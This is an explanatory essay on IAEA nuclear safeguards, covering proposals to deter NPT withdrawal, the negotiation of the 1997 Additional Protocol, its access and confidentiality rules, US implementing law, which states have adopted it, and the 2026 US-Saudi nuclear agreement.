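Pierre Goldschmidt headed the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the NPT. His paper *Securing Irreversible IAEA Safeguards to Close the Next NPT Loophole* (2015) proposes reviving the older kind of agreement that covers a particular plant. Such an agreement does not depend on the NPT and ends only when the state has given up the supplied items or they are no longer usable for nuclear purposes. Each state would sign one for its enrichment and reprocessing plants in addition to its comprehensive agreement, and it would apply only if the comprehensive agreement lapsed.

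A state that left the NPT to build a bomb would then have to either break another agreement, which would give the Security Council a clear legal ground to act, or build new plants, which would take years. Goldschmidt wants the nuclear powers to accept the same agreements for the civilian plants they have offered for inspection, and he wants Germany, Japan and the Netherlands to sign early, so that the rule does not look like another double standard.

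North Korea has already been a small test case. In 1977 it signed an agreement of this older kind for a research reactor and a related facility. If Goldschmidt is right that such agreements stay in force after a state leaves the NPT, North Korea was still obliged to give inspectors access to both sites after 2003, but it gave them none.

Suppliers could also demand their equipment back. Export rules that the main supplier states adopted in 2013 require "effective safeguards in perpetuity" for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Officials from several of these states told Goldschmidt that they would enforce the rule by reserving a right to take the equipment back if safeguards ended. He thinks it unrealistic to expect a government that has just expelled inspectors to return its centrifuges. Returning a reactor that had been running for years would be even harder, because it would be highly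 radioactive.

In September 2009 the Security Council included part of the idea in Resolution 1887. It urged suppliers to sell nuclear goods only to states that agree to keep safeguards on those goods, and on any bomb material made with them, even after their safeguards agreement ends. The resolution is not binding and does not cover what a state has built for itself.

Goldschmidt has also asked the Council to adopt a binding rule before anyone knows which state it will affect. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT*, the rule would give the IAEA wider powers in any state found in non-compliance and bar any state that leaves the treaty from making weapons with plants and material that had been under safeguards. The table compares how these proposals would have applied to the Yongbyon reactor, which North Korea built itself and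 used to make its first plutonium.

| Proposal | Would it have covered the Yongbyon reactor? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return of supplied equipment | No | The departing state has to cooperate |
| Resolution 1887 | No | It is not binding |
| Goldschmidt's agreements for single plants | Only if North Korea had signed one for the reactor | States can decline to sign |
| Binding Security Council rule | Yes | Any permanent member can veto it |

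### Would states enter what they cannot leave?

However, governments may refuse to join an arrangement they can never leave. The NPT's history supports this objection. The treaty attracted wary industrial states with a limited first term and a right to withdraw, and even so West Germany, Italy and Japan took years to ratify it.

The objection has less force for the NPT today, because nearly every state has already joined and only one has left. Goldschmidt's proposal would also affect very few countries at first. In 2015 he counted six non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty with enrichment or reprocessing plants: Argentina, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Japan and the Netherlands. He argues that the five other than Iran have no intention of leaving, so they would give up almost nothing by signing. But for the same reason, their signatures would prevent little. A government that wants to keep the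 option of leaving has the most reason to refuse, and under the present rules nobody can make it sign.

A right to leave can also help the countries that stay. North Korea's notice in 1993 gave other governments three months' warning and a deadline for negotiations, and the talks led to the eight-year freeze. Without a lawful way out, North Korea might have broken the treaty in secret for longer. Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, observes that governments' failure to deter withdrawal is not due to "a lack of ideas".

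The events of 1993 support him. North Korea was still a member, the IAEA had formally found it in breach, and the Security Council had the legal authority to act, yet the Council imposed no penalty. If safeguards had survived withdrawal, the Council would have been in the same position in 2003, with a clear violation and members who disagreed about what to do. Such safeguards would help most against a government that cares about staying within the law, but that government is also less likely to leave. The drawback of permanence would appear sooner in a new treaty, on AI or anything else, because the states whose membership matters most would still be deciding whether to join.

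## 1993 to 1997: negotiating the Additional Protocol

In August 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the IAEA's director general told the Board of Governors that Iraq had breached its safeguards agreement, and the agency's permanent staff, the Secretariat, began to review the whole safeguards system. The review led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors ask to visit almost any place in a country that accepts it, including private premises that have never held nuclear material. Between 1991 and 1997, governments argued about how far the agency could go without new consent, and about what should happen when the owner of such premises refuses to let inspectors in.

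The fullest account of the talks is *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). They wrote it for Brookhaven National Laboratory with funding from the US Department of Energy, so their interpretations may lean towards the US government's. But they go through the official records meeting by meeting and report the views of many delegations. *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on the international law blog Arms Control Law, praises the review for this. The official records are only summaries and leave out the private bargaining.

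### Old powers and new consent

The first proposals were modest. In February 1992 the Secretariat suggested that states report their trade in nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and a year later the Board endorsed a voluntary reporting scheme. In 1993 a group of outside advisers recommended going much further, and the Secretariat set up Programme 93+2 to assess and test their ideas. The programme was named for the plan to start in 1993 and finish within two years, in time for the conference on extending the NPT.

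The programme soon ran into a legal question, because comprehensive agreements cover undeclared as well as declared nuclear material but give inspectors few explicit powers to look for undeclared material. In February 1995 the Secretariat described two ways to read the agreements. On the generous reading, the agency's duty to verify that nothing is missing from a declaration implies the powers needed to do so. On the strict reading, the agency has only the powers stated in the text, even if it needs others to carry out that duty.

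Spain leaned towards the generous reading and thought the Board might settle the matter with a declaration. Egypt preferred the strict reading. France, speaking for the European Union, and Sudan, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77, wanted new legal commitments for anything beyond the existing agreements. The Secretariat had the most to gain from the generous reading but was wary of it. It pointed out that each safeguards agreement is a contract with a particular state, which the agency cannot reinterpret alone. It also wanted something more stable than voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw at any time.

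In May 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. The Board approved the first part in June, and the second became the basis of the Additional Protocol.

| Subject | Part 1: possible under existing agreements | Part 2: needed new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Work that uses nuclear material | Work on enrichment, reactors or fuel that uses no nuclear material |
| Environmental samples | Places that inspectors could already enter | Other places in the country |
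| Visits without warning | Routine inspections at agreed strategic points | The other buildings on a nuclear site |
| Industry | Early designs of new nuclear plants | Mines, and factories that make items such as centrifuge parts |

This division avoided a long quarrel, but Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Protocol's existence suggests, politically and perhaps legally, that the agency cannot use the new powers in a state that has not accepted them. The blog Arms Control Law uses their history against Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's chief safeguards lawyer, in a dispute over whether a comprehensive agreement alone allows the agency to investigate undeclared material. The record supports the blog on particular methods, since few governments thought that inspectors could already make routine visits to undeclared workshops. It gives the blog less support on the agency's general duty,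 because in March 1995 the Board decided that safeguards under comprehensive agreements should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct.

### The committee and the nuclear powers

In June 1996 the Board set up a committee, known as Committee 24, to draft the Protocol. It met in four rounds between July 1996 and April 1997. The Secretariat had already written three drafts, and the committee's chairman wrote three more.

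As in the 1960s, states without nuclear weapons wanted to know what the five nuclear powers would accept. Britain presented wording, agreed by all five, that let each choose the measures it thought useful. This was a small concession, but Germany and Japan insisted on seeing the choices before they committed themselves. The chairman therefore arranged for the five to announce their choices at the meeting where the Board would approve the Protocol, so that the two groups would move with "a certain degree of parallelism".

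On 15 May 1997 the United States offered to accept the whole Protocol except where national security was directly at stake. Britain and France offered measures for activities that involved non-nuclear-weapon states. Russia and China made similar offers but would not allow visits. The Board then approved the text, and Rosenthal and colleagues believe the Board could not have reached consensus without these commitments. India, Pakistan and Cuba, which had no comprehensive agreements, had used about three-quarters of their interventions in the committee to object to any suggestion that the Protocol might apply to them.

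### What a state must declare

The model Protocol requires a state with a comprehensive agreement to tell the agency about much more than its nuclear material. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, a memorandum that Kerr and Nikitin (2017) wrote for the US Congress, lists the main items:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it uses no nuclear material
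- the contents and use of every building on a nuclear site
- the scale of work at factories that make certain items for enrichment, reprocessing or reactors
- uranium mines and mills, with their production capacity
- exports of listed equipment, and imports when the agency asks for confirmation
- the government's approved plans for its nuclear industry over the next ten years

The agency uses these details to look for inconsistencies. If a country can make far more centrifuge tubes than its declared enrichment plant needs, the agency should ask where the rest are going. The Secretariat wanted figures for each factory's annual output and capacity. Brazil and Belgium objected that firms would regard output as commercially sensitive, and Germany argued that rough magnitudes would be enough to reveal a mismatch. The committee settled for a description of the "scale of operations".

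### When inspectors may ask for access

The drafters called visits under the Protocol "complementary access" to distinguish them from routine inspections. Japan, Brazil and Egypt proposed allowing these visits only to resolve a question or an inconsistency in the state's declaration. Australia, Sweden and others replied that Iraq had hidden its work on a site that inspectors visited regularly, and that inspectors needed to check such sites even when nothing in the paperwork looked wrong.

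The committee gave each side part of what it wanted, depending on the place.

| Place | When inspectors may ask | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site, and other declared places with nuclear material or ore | Selectively, to check that nothing undeclared is there | No exception |
| A decommissioned nuclear plant | To confirm that it is out of use | No exception |
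| Declared laboratories and factories without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Any other place in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | It must make every reasonable effort at nearby places or by other means |

The agency may not check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically", even on nuclear sites. Many governments thought routine inspectors already did too much by rote. Brazil wanted to go further and allow access only for a "significant" inconsistency. The committee refused, because a state could then have delayed any visit by disputing whether the inconsistency was significant.

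At undeclared places, inspectors rely mainly on environmental samples, which can be of dust, soil, water or plants. The Protocol also provides for sampling across a whole region, but only after the Board approves the method and its procedures. European governments doubted that regional sampling would work on a continent where rivers flow past nuclear plants in several countries.

### Two hours or two days

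Complementary access normally requires at least 24 hours' notice. When inspectors are already on a nuclear site for other work, they can ask to see any other part of it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The request must be in writing and give the reasons.

The Secretariat had originally proposed requiring no notice from inspectors who were already on a site. It argued that an inspector in a control room who asked what was behind a door should not have to wait a day to find out, but conceded that a locked building nearby might take longer to open. Japan and Belgium wanted 24 hours' notice everywhere, while Algeria proposed 36 hours and Egypt and Syria at least 48. Argentina warned that getting access to private property could take more than 24 hours.

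Field trials supported the Secretariat's position. In 34 of 35 attempts, inspectors got into the requested location within 15 minutes. But the host countries had agreed to the trials, so the results showed only that short notice was practical for a willing state. Germany proposed the compromise of 24 hours' and two hours' notice, and Japan secured the reference to exceptional circumstances, by which it meant something like a "hot pursuit". Under the text, the agency decides when circumstances are exceptional.

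A day's notice gives a state time to move a machine out of a building, but removing every particle of uranium the machine left behind is much harder. Sampling for those particles therefore makes up for some of what inspectors lose by giving notice.

### Protecting secrets

States accepted visits to so many places partly because the Protocol gives them a right to managed access, which lets them keep inspectors from seeing unrelated secrets. A state might cover a control panel or turn off a screen. The committee spent much of its time discussing which reasons for limiting access to permit. Germany wanted to protect information that could help someone make a bomb, and cited its long-standing agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge designs secret. Belgium proposed security measures against theft as another reason. Australia suggested "national security"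 and Germany "classified" information, but the Netherlands objected that a government could classify anything it liked.

The final text allows managed access to prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons, to meet safety and security requirements, and to protect commercial secrets. The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but it must still let the agency do what is necessary to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there. Greece wanted the text to specify that the agency decides what is necessary. The chairman thought this superfluous because everyone understood it, so inspectors have to rely on the committee's records on this point. The committee never explained how the state and the agency should negotiate managed access when a visit is due in two hours.

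Governments also worried about whether the agency would keep their secrets. Japan wanted detailed rules on confidentiality like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Germany proposed that every member state treat a leak by agency staff as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and Brazil noted that inspectors who had left the agency would be hard to prosecute. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" for protecting confidential information, with rules for staff and procedures for suspected breaches, but sets no penalties. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically. Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had broken its earlier promise of confidentiality, but it was about to receive far more information. The negotiators finished nearly two years before newspapers reported that the United States had spied through UNSCOM.

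### A request to visit a workshop

To see how these rules work together, suppose a small private company makes carbon-fibre tubes in a country without nuclear weapons that has accepted the Protocol. The company has no nuclear material, and the government has never mentioned it to the IAEA. An IAEA analyst reads in a trade journal that the company has bought a machine suitable for making rotor tubes for gas centrifuges. A state must declare any factory that makes such tubes.

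The analyst is free to rely on the trade journal. South Korea had proposed that only a state's own declarations and the results of earlier visits should justify sampling at such a place, but the Secretariat objected that this would rule out public information, and no other government supported the proposal. The agency must first give the government a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of a visit. The government answers that the company makes frames for racing bicycles. The agency is not satisfied, because the machine is far more precise than a bicycle requires.

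The agency sends a written request at least 24 hours before the visit, giving its reasons and listing what the inspectors will do. Because the workshop is undeclared, they can insist only on environmental samples at first. They arrive during working hours, accompanied by government officials. The owner fears that competitors will learn how he sets up his machine, so the government asks for managed access and he covers the controls. The inspectors wipe the machine, the workbench and the floor. If he tried to cover the whole machine, the agency could reply that it needed a sample from it.

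The agency, the state and a reserve store each get a share of the sample, so the state can run its own tests. The agency must report on the visit within 60 days and give its results within 30 days of establishing them. Particles of enriched uranium would be strong evidence that something in the workshop had been used for enrichment. Clean samples would prove much less, because a workshop that only makes tubes has no reason to handle uranium.

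If the samples do not settle the question, the inspectors may come back to look around and use radiation detectors, but they need the government's agreement to measure the tubes or read the order book. If the government had declared the workshop, they could have examined the relevant production and shipping records without that agreement. The Protocol gives inspectors weaker powers in a workshop the state has failed to declare than in one it has declared.

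Suppose the owner refuses a second visit, and the government claims its constitution does not allow it to force him. The Protocol still requires the government to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay, at nearby places or in some other way. The government might offer samples from the yard next door, or persuade the company's customers to show their invoices. But the Protocol does not define a reasonable effort, so the agency might object that the government has never asked a court for permission to enter.

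The director general could then call for a special inspection, according to Kerr and Nikitin, but after North Korea nobody could assume that the state would let inspectors in. Withholding the agency's broader conclusion about a country is a milder sanction, but probably more useful against most governments. The agency cannot draw that conclusion until it has dealt with every open question, so a state that wants it has a reason to find a way to give inspectors access to the workshop.

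### Can a constitution limit an inspection?

The 1971 model agreement contains no exceptions for national constitutions. It hardly needed any, because governments already licensed and supervised the plants it covered. The Protocol extends to ordinary laboratories and machine shops and, for soil samples, to land with no business on it. In most countries, people can expect more privacy in these places than in a nuclear plant. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a choice between a much weaker Protocol and a large expansion of state control over private activity.

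Germany was the first to raise the problem, telling the Board in December 1995 that many separate bodies in industry and science carried out nuclear work and that the state did not register or license most of it. At the committee's first meetings in July 1996, Germany proposed that a state's duty to provide information should be subject to the laws in force there. Belgium offered similar wording. The Secretariat answered that this would give a state "carte blanche" to pass laws that neutralised the Protocol. In October it added that a state that enters a treaty undertakes to bring its laws into line with the treaty and cannot later use those laws to excuse a breach.

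The Secretariat's argument was sound, but its own early drafts had made a similar exception for visits. They required a state to give access to places without nuclear material, but let it first take into account its constitutional duties on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures". By October 1996 the Secretariat regretted this wording and wanted no mention of constitutions anywhere. In January 1997 Germany instead proposed extending the exception to every visit, even to places with nuclear material. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the proposal, but 17 states spoke against it.

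Governments disagreed over whether a state can promise what its citizens have a right to refuse. Australia thought the promise had to prevail, since a state could not sign a treaty and then avoid its duties by citing conditions at home. Germany insisted that every article had to protect individual rights, especially those guaranteed by a constitution. Spain agreed that international law came first, but pointed out that the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property, so some governments could not accept it. It suggested strict duties for activities under state control and a duty of best efforts for the rest.

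The committee adopted much the same division, using the phrase "every reasonable effort", which Japan and Britain had promoted. The phrase applies to access to places without nuclear material and to information about private research, which the chairman had moved out of the list of firm duties after the October meetings. A state needs to seek such information only about enrichment, reprocessing and the treatment of certain dangerous wastes. Private research on reactor design or fuel manufacture that uses no nuclear material was dropped.

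Mexico complained that "every reasonable effort" was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman replied that it meant a very serious effort. Mexico had a point, because a government with no legal power to question a private laboratory can make a sincere effort and still learn nothing. But without that wording, governments that could not promise more would have had to stay out of the protocol or accept an obligation they might be unable to meet.

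Germany also got "the rights of individuals" into the preamble, as something the agency must respect. The United States and Britain opposed the phrase at first, but the United States later included it in the wording that the committee adopted. A preamble guides how a treaty is interpreted but creates no duties, so this one doesn't require inspectors to have a warrant. The clauses on reasonable effort, and any protections in his own country's law, are what protect the owner of the workshop.

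Germany had commercial reasons to want limits as well, since its firms owned some of the secrets inspectors might see. But it did not seek a general exemption. When Algeria proposed in January 1997 that a state's duty to report should take its legislation into account, Germany replied that countries would mostly have to adapt their laws to the Protocol.

### The demands of sovereignty

Egypt proposed a broader preamble clause that would have taken into account a state's constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". Chile, Syria, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Algeria wanted to keep it. Seventeen states, including South Africa, Turkey and most of the Western states, asked the chairman to delete it. They argued that the committee had already allowed for constitutions, and that states exercise their sovereignty when they take on duties and waive rights by joining a treaty. The judges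 in the *Wimbledon* case had reasoned the same way in 1923. The chairman dropped the clause, and Rosenthal and colleagues found no further discussion of sovereignty in the committee's records.

Egypt's clause would have given any government a vague reason to refuse almost any visit. But the reply to it, like the court's in 1923, does little for a workshop owner, who does not sign the Protocol and may live under an unelected government. The states that rejected Egypt's clause could still consistently accept Germany's, because Germany's protects people like the workshop owner rather than governments.

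### How the United States wrote the Protocol into law

The United States signed its own version in June 1998. In a letter read to the Board the year before, President Clinton had promised to accept every provision except in cases involving "information or locations of direct national security significance". The signed text contains this exclusion, and the American government decides when it applies. According to the James Martin Center, the United States also keeps the right to decide when and where to use managed access.

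Committee 24 had refused to let other states cite national security even as a reason for managed access. Kerr and Nikitin note that the agency can ask non-nuclear-weapon states for access to military facilities, but the United States can exclude such places entirely. As with the earlier voluntary offers, inspectors would learn little from their visits. According to the James Martin Center, the American protocol was meant to help the agency develop better methods for use elsewhere. But the Protocol brought American companies visits and paperwork, which raised questions about private property.

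The Senate consented to the American protocol in 2004, but officials still needed legal powers to collect declarations from companies and bring inspectors onto their premises. Congress granted these powers in December 2006 in the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, which it passed as part of a law on nuclear trade with India. The protocol took effect on 6 January 2009.

The Act had to comply with the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. Under Supreme Court decisions, government inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter private business premises, although the rule is looser for closely regulated industries. Under the Act, an American official must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which the owner may refuse for any reason or none. The government can then ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant.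 It doesn't need evidence of a crime, but it must show, among other things, that the Protocol covers the place and permits the planned visit. The judge normally decides without hearing the owner.

Visits at two hours' notice or less are an exception, because there may be no time to find a judge. Officials can then enter without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows. These visits take place on nuclear sites, whose owners are already closely regulated.

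Congress also tried to keep the visits from being used to collect other information. Unless the Protocol requires it, inspectors may not see a firm's financial, pricing, personnel or research data. Federal environmental and workplace safety officials may not join a visit to private premises, presumably so that a company that admits international inspectors does not risk a domestic fine.

If the carbon-fibre workshop were in Ohio, its owner could lawfully turn the inspectors away until a judge issued a warrant. After that, wilfully blocking the visit would be an offence. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States would still have to make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's question in some other way.

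## 1997 to 2026: who accepted the Additional Protocol, who refused and what inspection changed

Australia was the first state to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in December 1997. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force by June 2026. The five nuclear-weapon states and India have their own versions, which brings the total to 146.

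Most of these states joined early. *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hibbs, 2012) counted 115 in April 2012, so about two new states a year have joined since then, down from about eight. *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (IAEA, 2025) reports that 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no Protocol in force in mid-2025. Most states without one have few or no nuclear activities, and Hibbs reports that some of their governments did not object to the Protocol but knew little about it.

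A few holdouts matter much more. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela were the states with significant nuclear activities and no Protocol in force in 2012, and none had brought one into force by 2022. Iran had applied the Protocol for two periods without ratifying it. Saudi Arabia, which plans to build power reactors and produce its own fuel, has also refused it.

### Why governments said yes

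Governments accept the Additional Protocol partly to learn what their neighbours are doing. Hibbs quotes John Carlson, Australia's former head of safeguards, as saying that states want to know their neighbours have no secret weapons programmes, and to give the same assurance about themselves.

Joining can provide that assurance because an honest government has less to lose by it than a dishonest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reputation for peaceful intentions is worth 10 units to a government, and the paperwork and visits are a burden of 2. An honest government gains 8 by joining. A government with a secret programme also risks exposure, which would make it lose 100. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding the programme, joining leaves that government 12 worse off. If they have only a 5% chance, it gains 3 and will join too. Its neighbours then learn nothing from its signature,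 so the value of joining as a signal depends on how good the inspectors are.

South Korea's case supports this reasoning, although its signature on the Protocol proved little. From 1994 other governments gave the IAEA information about South Korean research on enriching uranium with lasers, and in 1997 environmental samples contained particles of plutonium. South Korea denied any undeclared work for nearly a decade and refused when inspectors asked informally to see the lasers. It signed its Protocol in 1999 while still hiding the experiments, and disclosed them only when it had to apply the new rules. The Protocol took effect in February 2004, and that summer South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium, in amounts thousands of times too small for a bomb. Canada and Sweden also disclosed old work they had not reported.

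Rebecca Davis Gibbons, a political scientist, gives American diplomacy much of the credit for the spread of such agreements. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she argues that governments with close ties to the United States tend to join after ordinary persuasion, while others need inducements or pressure. Her cases include Japan, Indonesia and Egypt. Japan took six years to ratify the NPT after signing it, but was among the first states with a large nuclear industry to bring the Protocol into force, in December 1999. Indonesia, a leader among developing countries, had accepted it in September 1999. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, when it was moving closer to Washington and wanted to buy reactors, but it has not accepted the Protocol despite decades of American military aid.

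If Gibbons is right, the Protocol spread through American influence as well as agreement with its aims, and both seem to have played a part. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has often resisted new inspection duties at conferences, yet Hibbs counted 75 members that had individually concluded a Protocol. Mexico complained in international meetings about the extra burdens, then accepted the Protocol. A government that objects publicly but still signs may have given in to pressure or decided that the burden was small.

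### Conditions set by suppliers

States that sell nuclear technology can also encourage adoption by making the Protocol a condition of sale. In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 46 members, agreed to do this for enrichment and reprocessing technology, though the rule is not legally binding. Because Brazil objected, the group accepted regional inspection systems, such as the one Brazil shares with Argentina, as an alternative.

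The group had considered requiring the Protocol for all nuclear trade. Opponents warned that resentful governments would sign it and then fail to carry it out, which would discredit it everywhere. Hibbs rejects this argument because a Protocol in force is as binding as any other safeguards agreement, and the IAEA can report a violation to its Board. He is right about the law, but inspectors depend on governments' cooperation, and a resentful official can do a lot of harm without clearly breaking a rule.

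In 2012 only Australia explicitly required an Additional Protocol for any trade in nuclear material and equipment. Russia is building four power reactors for Egypt, which has no Protocol. A government that wants reactors but not an enrichment plant can therefore still buy them without a Protocol.

### How heavy is the burden?

For Sweden's radiation safety authority, the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood surveyed 20 states and Euratom about their experience with the Protocol. The states ranged from those with large nuclear industries to those with almost no nuclear activity. According to a summary by the Vienna research centre that Rockwood then directed (VCDNP, 2018), the participants found that the benefits outweighed the difficulties, and Euratom and almost all the states reported fewer inspection visits than before. Many also gained better control over exports and better cooperation between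 their ministries.

The Additional Protocol gives inspectors more rights but can lead to fewer visits, because the IAEA relaxes its routine checks once it has drawn the broader conclusion about a state. For spent reactor fuel, for example, it can aim to detect a loss within a year instead of three months. A state that hides fuel would still need an undeclared reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, and the agency has some confidence that no such plant exists.

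The survey weakens the argument that the Protocol is too expensive for ordinary states. It is less useful for predicting how the holdouts would fare, since every participant had already decided to accept the Protocol. It also reports only what governments thought, and a laboratory that has to fill in new declarations may gain nothing from fewer inspections at a distant power station.

### Brazil and Argentina

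Brazil and Argentina have a better reason than cost for not accepting the Additional Protocol, because they already have their own inspection system. In the 1970s and 1980s they were rivals with uninspected enrichment programmes. Their new civilian leaders began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries created ABACC, a joint inspectorate in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A separate agreement lets the IAEA inspect both countries. Brazil's 1988 constitution also restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. They did all this before joining the NPT, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

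Argentina and Brazil can fairly claim that they ended their nuclear rivalry by choice, each watched by a neighbour with good reason to look carefully. Brazil also has secrets to protect. Its navy developed the country's centrifuges and wants to build a nuclear-powered submarine. In 2004 Brazil kept inspectors from seeing the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant until the two sides agreed to keep much of the equipment hidden.

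Brazil's most important objection concerns disarmament. Its 2008 defence strategy rejected any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on giving up their weapons. Since the treaty became permanent, refusing new duties has been one of the few ways left for non-nuclear-weapon states to put pressure on them.

Brazil's case for refusing the Additional Protocol is strongest on its intentions and weaker on inspection. Argentine officials privately told foreign colleagues that the refusal troubled them because ABACC, unlike the Protocol, does not provide for short-notice inspections. They did not suspect Brazil of wanting a bomb but thought the Protocol would give them more assurance. Argentina has nevertheless been reluctant to join without Brazil. Managed access could protect much of what Brazil wants to keep secret, and there is little sign that Brazil's refusal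 has made any nuclear power disarm faster.

### Egypt and Israel

Egyptian officials sometimes say they will not accept the Protocol until Israel disarms. Egypt accepted comprehensive safeguards, while Israel, with which it had fought several wars, stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Egypt supported making the treaty permanent in 1995 partly because of the promise of a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which is still unfulfilled.

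The Protocol would add inspections in Egypt, which had already accepted inspections, but do nothing about Israel's weapons. Egypt would get some reassurance about its other neighbours if they also joined, but it could get most of that without joining itself.

Egypt's own record weakens its case for refusing the Protocol. In the mid-2000s the IAEA found that Egyptian scientists had carried out small nuclear experiments without reporting them. The agency found no sign of a weapons programme, but the Protocol should help inspectors detect this kind of work. Egypt's refusal also hurts countries such as Libya and Sudan, which have no influence over Israel and have the same interest in knowing what Egypt is doing whether or not Israel disarms.

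### Four complaints of discrimination

Brazil and Egypt each make a version of a general complaint, that the states with the most dangerous weapons face the weakest rules. The most familiar evidence is the slow progress on disarmament under Article VI. Three other disputes have added to the complaint since the Protocol was adopted.

The exemption for India is probably the most damaging. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, a state outside the NPT could buy most nuclear goods only if it placed its whole nuclear programme under safeguards. In September 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which had refused the treaty and tested bombs. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors, built or planned, under IAEA safeguards and kept the rest outside them. It later accepted an Additional Protocol that critics consider a weak version of the 1997 model, according to the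 Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

Inspectors gained access to more reactors than before, which supporters of the exemption could cite in its favor. But India could now import uranium for those reactors and save more of its own for weapons. Other states had given up the bomb partly in exchange for nuclear trade, and India now had both the bomb and the trade. The commercial argument for the deal has also proved weak, since no American company has sold India a reactor.

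Nuclear-weapon states fuel their submarines without inspection. Other states have the right to take submarine fuel out of safeguards, but none has yet done so. In 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. British and American naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium, and China called the plan a proliferation risk. Australia replied that it would receive the reactors sealed, would not enrich or reprocess fuel, and would work out special inspection arrangements with the agency.

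Those are real safeguards, and Australia has a good record. But Brazil wants to use the same exemption for uranium it enriches itself, to a lower level. If governments trust Australia with weapons-grade fuel because it has powerful allies, Brazil will reasonably ask which rule it has failed to meet. If they treat the cases alike, a less trustworthy state could later use a submarine programme as an excuse to remove uranium from inspection.

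### Should inspectors treat states differently?

The fourth complaint is about how the IAEA divides its effort. The agency used to apply much the same checks to each type of plant wherever the plant was, so most inspection took place in countries with large nuclear industries, such as Canada, Germany and Japan. It now designs a separate approach for each state.

Analysts first list the routes by which the state could obtain enough material for a bomb, including through secret plants. They estimate how long each route would take and class it as near term (up to two years), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more). They set higher detection goals for short routes and for those that use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, then choose inspections and other checks to meet those goals. A country with an enrichment plant would therefore usually get more attention than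 one with only a small research reactor.

Russia began to object strongly in 2012, and several other governments shared its concerns. They feared that the IAEA would judge a government's intentions as well as its technical abilities, and that hostile governments would feed it misleading intelligence. The IAEA published long explanations in 2013 and 2014. It maintains that it can use technical factors to "differentiate between States without discrimination". By mid-2025 it had applied its latest method to 45 states, and for almost all states the expected number of field activities had stayed the same or fallen.

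Treating all plants equally was also unfair, because a country with many harmless reactors bore most of the inspection. The newer approach uses a small budget more sensibly. But all 45 states had a Protocol and the agency's broader conclusion, so the most contentious cases are still to come. The agency also keeps its detailed analyses confidential, so a government cannot check whether its rival has received the same treatment.

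### Can unequal rules be worth accepting?

A non-nuclear-weapon state may still be better off under these rules than without them. For example, two neighbours that could each build a bomb might each most want to be the only one with a bomb, but would rather neither had one than both did. Inspection lets both hold back, which neither would dare to do if the other might be building a bomb in secret. They benefit even if the United States and Russia never dismantle another warhead, because their main fear was of each other.

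This is a good answer for Argentina and Brazil, and it probably explains why so many states that resent the NPT remain in it, but it is a poor answer for Egypt, whose strongest rival is outside the treaty. It also shows only that the bargain is better than no inspection at all. A worker who accepts a low wage because the alternative is no job can still complain that the employer could afford to pay more. Similarly, the nuclear powers could offer more disarmament, more inspection of their civilian plants and fewer exemptions for friends without losing what they gain from the treaty.

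### What the US-Saudi agreement requires

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation. They had negotiated for more than a decade, partly because Saudi Arabia refused to accept the Protocol, until the Trump administration stopped requiring it. President Trump later insisted that Saudi Arabia also join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the agreement contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, predicts that the agreement will take effect later that month.

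Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and recently gave up a protocol for states with very little nuclear material that had exempted it from most inspections. A second agreement with the United States gives IAEA inspectors further rights at "covered sites", where all conversion, enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place. The IAEA's Board must approve the arrangement before such cooperation can begin.

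| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the US-Saudi safeguards agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice access | Limited | Covered sites, at 24 hours' notice or 2 if inspectors are already there | All nuclear sites, with the same usual notice |
| Uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone | No regular access | Apparently no regular access | Access on request |
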